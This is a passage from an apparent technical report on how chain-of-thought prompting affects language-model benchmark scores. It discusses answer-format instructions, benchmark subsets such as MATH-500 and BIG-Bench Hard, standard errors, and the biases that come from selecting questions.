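| SQuAD-v2 (questions about a passage) | 44.7 | 53.5 | 62.0 |

The strict instruction lowers the GSM8K score by 30.5 points, but it also forbids reasoning, so the drop is mostly the familiar difference between direct answers and chain of thought. Comparing the soft instruction with no format better isolates the effect of the format. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the soft instruction did not lower scores, and it raised them slightly on most of these benchmarks.

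It did lower accuracy on questions about a passage, by 11.4 points on HotpotQA and 8.5 on SQuAD-v2. For these benchmarks, the instruction also required the model to quote the passage exactly. A model that replies freely can give a longer answer that includes the right phrase, and a judge may accept it. Some of the loss may therefore come from stricter grading rather than worse reasoning.

For chain-of-thought runs on mathematics or multiple choice, the evidence favours asking for a fixed last line and leaving the rest of the reply free. On questions about a passage, an evaluator can let the model answer without requiring a fixed last line, then extract the answer with a second call. On TriviaQA, where answers are also names and short phrases, this method raised Qwen3-32B's score from 42.7% with answer-is-correct to 55.3%.

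## MATH and BIG-Bench Hard: why only part of a benchmark is run

Evaluators often run chain of thought on only part of a benchmark. They generate fewer long outputs and can leave out the questions whose answers are hardest to grade, but this also changes what the score means. For example, evaluators use at least four different subsets of MATH, and BIG-Bench Hard is itself a small subset of BIG-Bench.

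### MATH and its parts

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty. Each comes with a worked solution that ends with the answer in a typeset box. Formatting rules give most answers a single correct form, such as a simplified fraction for a probability, so a program can compare a model's answer with the correct one.

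Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students the same 20 test problems. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The best model, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics, solved 6.9% of the full test set when it answered directly.

The same model solved only 5.3% when prompted to write out a full solution first. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that an early mistake led to errors in everything the model wrote afterwards. The result fits Wei and colleagues' finding a year later that small models lose accuracy with chain of thought. Hendrycks and colleagues also extrapolated from direct answers that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Three years later, Llama 3.1 70B, with 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters, gained 41.6 points on MATH from chain of thought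 alone in Sprague and colleagues' runs.

Many evaluators now use MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test set that came out of a training experiment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to judge solutions one step at a time, using human labels for each step. They had begun to label several solutions to the same training problem and worried that the model would overfit to those problems. So they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested on the other 500, which they had picked at random. They did not do this to make testing cheaper. The 500 problems resemble the full test set in subject and difficulty.

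Lightman and colleagues also published their labelled data, which includes the other 4,500 test problems. Any model trained on that data was therefore trained on those problems, which is now a further reason to report only the 500.

Epoch AI runs only the 1,324 test problems at level 5, the hardest level. It said models had not yet saturated these problems, with scores still well below the maximum, so it could focus on the most informative questions without running all 5,000. That reason is out of date. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) wrote in *MathArena* that recent models had largely saturated MATH and were close to saturating the 2024 AIME, a competition of about level 5 difficulty.

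Ariel and colleagues kept only the 398 MATH-500 problems with numeric answers, probably because a program can compare numbers more easily than square roots or algebraic expressions. This may have changed the mix of subjects slightly, because most answers in number theory and counting are numbers, while algebra and precalculus problems may more often have other kinds of answers.

### The 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard

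BIG-Bench Hard comes from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The tasks range from physics problems and logic puzzles to tests of social bias. Human raters attempted them to provide a baseline.

Suzgun and colleagues selected the hard subset in 2022. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their rules. They dropped every task that:

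- had more than three subtasks;
- had fewer than 103 examples;
- had no human baseline;
- used a metric other than multiple choice or exact match;
- had a published model score above that of the average human rater.

This left 23 tasks, divided into 27 subtasks. Suzgun and colleagues then drew 6,511 questions at random, up to 250 from each subtask. The limit must apply to subtasks, because 23 tasks with 250 questions each would give only 5,750.

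Only the last rule concerns difficulty. The others remove tasks that are awkward to run or score, so a program can grade everything in BIG-Bench Hard. The last rule also sets the baseline for later methods, because it keeps only tasks on which GPT-3, PaLM and other strong models of the time could not beat the average human rater when they answered directly.

BIG-Bench Hard's tasks fall into two broad groups, algorithmic ones such as evaluating Boolean expressions and language ones such as working out dates. This mix lowers the average gain from chain of thought. In Ariel and colleagues' tests, the top third of open-weight models by gain over requested answers improved by 69 points on GSM8K, 56 on MATH-500 and 26 on BIG-Bench Hard. Qwen4-Max gained 8.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard over requested answers and 16.2 over forced ones. These runs left out the two subtasks with free-form answers.

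*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a harder successor, shows how much the benefit can vary between tasks. It tested 13 models, and only the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored above 70% on any task. They scored 76.5% and 90.0% on counting objects, where no other model got above 11%. They scored 20.0% and 16.0% on choosing captions for New Yorker cartoons, below the best of the others at 23.0%. They also gained little on questions about sport. Reasoning may not explain all of the difference on counting, because the comparison is between different models, not one model under two protocols.

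### Reasons for running only a part

Limited compute is the most common reason for running only part of a benchmark. *Give me a hint* (2024) tests whether hints help models solve MATH problems. It used 700 problems "due to computational limitations", with 20 from each level in each subject. Level 5, the hardest, makes up 20% of that sample but 26% of the full test set.

The compute needed grows quickly when a benchmark has many versions. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends MMLU-Pro to 29 languages, with 11,759 scored questions in each. Running 36 models on all of them takes about 12 million chains of thought, and the team estimates that its evaluation used more than 10,000 GPU hours. For efficiency, it also released a lite version with 588 scored questions per language, which is 5% of the size and would need about 500 GPU hours.

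The lite scores differed from the full ones by an average of 1.14 points, and the order of the models hardly changed. Xuan and colleagues write that they sampled 20 questions from each of 14 disciplines, which would give 280, but the total is 588, or 42 per discipline.

Evaluators may also restrict chain of thought because it helps only on some subjects. Sprague and colleagues recommend selective use for this reason. Unlike when running a sample, the evaluator still scores every question but asks for reasoning on only some of them.

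Questions that every model answers correctly add cost without helping to rank the models. Epoch AI left out the four easier levels of MATH for this reason, and Balunovic and colleagues left the Kangaroo competition out of MathArena, their platform for testing models on new competition problems. MathArena also excludes models without a reasoning mode because they consistently do worse. Every model on its leaderboard therefore writes a chain of thought, so the results can't be used to measure how much chain of thought improves scores.

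Some problems have no answer that a program can check. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper on MathArena, describes leaving out problems that ask for a proof or a construction, and rewriting others to have a final answer when this did not make them much easier. Proofs need expert graders, and the 2025 version used two for each solution.

Leaving out proofs can make models look better at mathematics than they are. In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four final-answer competitions, while no model reached 40% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. The Olympiad problems are also harder, so the format explains only part of the gap, and models have improved a great deal since.

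The last reason is comparability with older scores. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM evaluation software, makes chain of thought optional on MATH. HELM's prompt contains eight example problems, following the original benchmark, and its scoring code matches the original. With chain of thought off, the examples show only answers, as they did when Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, so an evaluator can compare a new model's direct score with the 2021 scores. This comparison no longer holds when chain of thought is on, because the examples then include full solutions.

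### How much precision a subset gives up

A score on N questions is an estimate of how the model would do on an unlimited supply of similar ones. If its accuracy is p, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

and the score falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time. At 70% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.21, which gives these values for the parts of MATH.

| Part of MATH | Questions | Standard error (points) |
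|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,000 | 0.65 |
| Level 5 | 1,324 | 1.26 |
| Twenty per level and subject | 700 | 1.73 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.05 |
| MATH-500, numeric answers | 398 | 2.30 |

Running a tenth of the questions makes the sampling error about three times as large, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. On MATH-500, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will usually score between 66% and 74%.

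The GPT-2 result from 2021, a 1.6-point drop from 6.9% to 5.3%, would have been hard to detect on a 500-question subset. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points on 500 questions and 0.5 on 5,000.

Comparing two protocols on the same questions is more precise than this, because a question that both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference. Let f be the share of questions that chain of thought corrects and b the share that it spoils. The gain is f − b, and its standard error is

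√((f + b − (f − b)²) / N)

Suppose chain of thought corrects 7% of the answers and makes another 4% wrong, a gain of 3 points. The standard error of that gain is 0.5 points on 5,000 questions, so the gain is clear. On 500 questions it is 1.5 points, so the gain is only about two standard errors from zero.

MMLU-ProX's lite version has a standard error of 1.9 points per language at 70% accuracy, so the average difference of 1.14 points is no more than chance would produce. The ranking is more stable than the scores because every model answers the same 588 questions, so a hard sample lowers all the scores together.

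Asking each question several times reduces the standard error less than the number of answers suggests. Balunovic and colleagues collect four answers to each problem and count them all in N, so the 30 AIME problems give N = 120 and, at 90% accuracy, a standard error of 2.7 points. But a model that solves a problem once will often solve it again. If the four answers to each problem were always all right or all wrong, the effective N would be 30 and the standard error 5.5 points. The standard error for a new set of 30 problems lies between these.

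### What selective reasoning saves

Suppose 15% of a benchmark's questions need calculation, and chain of thought adds 20 points on those and nothing on the rest. The gain over the whole benchmark is 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. An evaluator who asks for reasoning only on the calculation questions still gets all 3 points, using about 15% of the tokens if the outputs are equally long.

The direct answers to the other questions add a little to this. With 400 tokens per chain of thought and 10 per direct answer, the average is 0.15 × 400 + 0.85 × 10 = 68.5 tokens per question, or 17% of the tokens needed to reason on every question. The saving is smaller if calculations take longer to write out. If they need 800 tokens and the other chains of thought need 400, selective use averages 128.5 tokens per question, or 28% of the 460 needed to reason on every question.

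To get the full 3 points, the evaluator must know which questions need calculation. The equals-sign test identifies them well, but often only after the model has written its reasoning. If the evaluator sorts by subject instead and misses a quarter of these questions, the gain falls to 2.25 points.

Running both protocols on a random 15% of the questions takes about the same number of tokens and requires no sorting. For a benchmark of 5,000 questions, the sample would be 750 questions. With the shares of corrected and spoiled answers used above, the estimated gain would be 3 points with a standard error of 1.2. The estimate is noisy but right on average, however chain of thought affects each kind of question.

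The selective run doesn't measure the effect of chain of thought on the other 85% of questions. If reasoning lowered accuracy there by 2 points, as it did on MMLU for some small models, using it on every question would gain only 3 − 1.7 = 1.3 points over direct answering. The selective score would still be 3 points above the direct one. That is a fair result for the mixed protocol, but it doesn't estimate the model's score with chain of thought on every question.

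### How the choice of questions biases the gain

In the same example, an evaluator who runs only the calculation questions will measure a gain of 20 points, almost seven times the gain on the whole benchmark. The number is correct for those questions, but readers who see only the benchmark's name will mistake it for the overall gain.

Chain of thought can raise a model's score on one part of a benchmark and lower it on another. In *SpaceCast-Bench*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how well models that take images can predict spatial relations after someone moves an object or rotates the whole scene. They ranked all 21 models with a chain-of-thought prompt and compared it with direct answers for six of them. For Qwen3.7-Plus, chain of thought helped on rotated scenes and hurt on unchanged scenes and single moved objects. For the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, the pattern was reversed. For both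 models, an evaluator who ran only the rotation questions would reach the opposite conclusion from one who ran only the others.

A subtler bias arises when evaluators keep only the questions a model got wrong. Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses on the other 400. It guesses about 100 correctly, for a score of about 70%. If the evaluator keeps only the roughly 300 questions the model missed, the model scores 0% on them by construction.

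Under greedy decoding, rerunning the same prompt would not reveal the problem, because the model would repeat the same wrong guesses. But almost any change to the prompt changes the guesses, and about 75 of the 300 will then be right. Adding "Let's think step by step" would appear to raise the score on these 300 questions from 0% to 25%, even if the reasoning were useless. On the full 1,000 questions, the score would stay at 70%.

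BIG-Bench Hard is less exposed to this kind of luck because Suzgun and colleagues selected whole tasks with at least 103 examples each. They also compared human raters with the best published model, so a lucky model score would have removed a task instead of keeping it. The larger problem is that they kept only tasks on which models answering directly had scored below people. Those tasks left room for the next method, chain of thought, to improve scores. They left out tasks that models already did well by answering directly, where reasoning could add little or even do harm. A gain on these 23 tasks is therefore weak evidence of a gain on the other 181.

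BIG-Bench Extra Hard adjusted its tasks until two reference models scored below 70%. This puts those two models at a disadvantage against others of similar ability, just as the MMLU-Pro filter disadvantaged the eight models that Wang and colleagues used. But most of the difficulty carried over to other models. DeepSeek R1 exceeded 70% on only 3 of the 23 tasks, and o3-mini on only 4.

Random sampling, as in MATH-500, avoids both biases. Epoch AI's choice of level 5 avoids the second, because the levels reflect how hard the problems are for people and do not depend on any model's answers. An evaluator who has already selected questions based on a model's failures can remove most of that bias by rerunning the old protocol on those questions with reworded prompts and measuring the gain from the new score.
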